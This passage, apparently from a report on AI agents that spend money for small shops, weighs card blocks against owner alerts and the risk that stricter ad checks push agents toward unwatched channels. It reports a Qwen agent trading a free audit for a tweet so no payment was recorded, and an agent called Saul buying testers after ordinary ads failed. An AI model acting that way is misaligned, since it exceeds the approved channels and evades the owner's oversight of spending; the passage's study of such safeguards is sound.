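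False alarms can do harm. If a card issuer froze the candle maker's card for a week in December, the shop could lose some of its best sales of the year. Automatic blocks should therefore apply only to clear breaches, such as a payment over the limit. Purchases that merely look odd should trigger a message to the owner instead. This lets a few bad purchases through, but a spending limit keeps them small.

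Stricter checks on ads could move spending to places with weaker checks, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Qwen agent got a tweet in return for a free audit, so there was no payment to record. Checks on ads can still help, because unwatched channels are often slower or reach fewer people, and the people an agent approaches can refuse or complain. But Saul bought its testers after failing to buy ordinary ads, so making advertising harder could sometimes lead to worse behaviour.

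Owners can reduce this risk by capping an agent's total spending and telling it to stop and ask when an approved channel doesn't work. Ad platforms can't impose such a cap because each sees only the money it receives.
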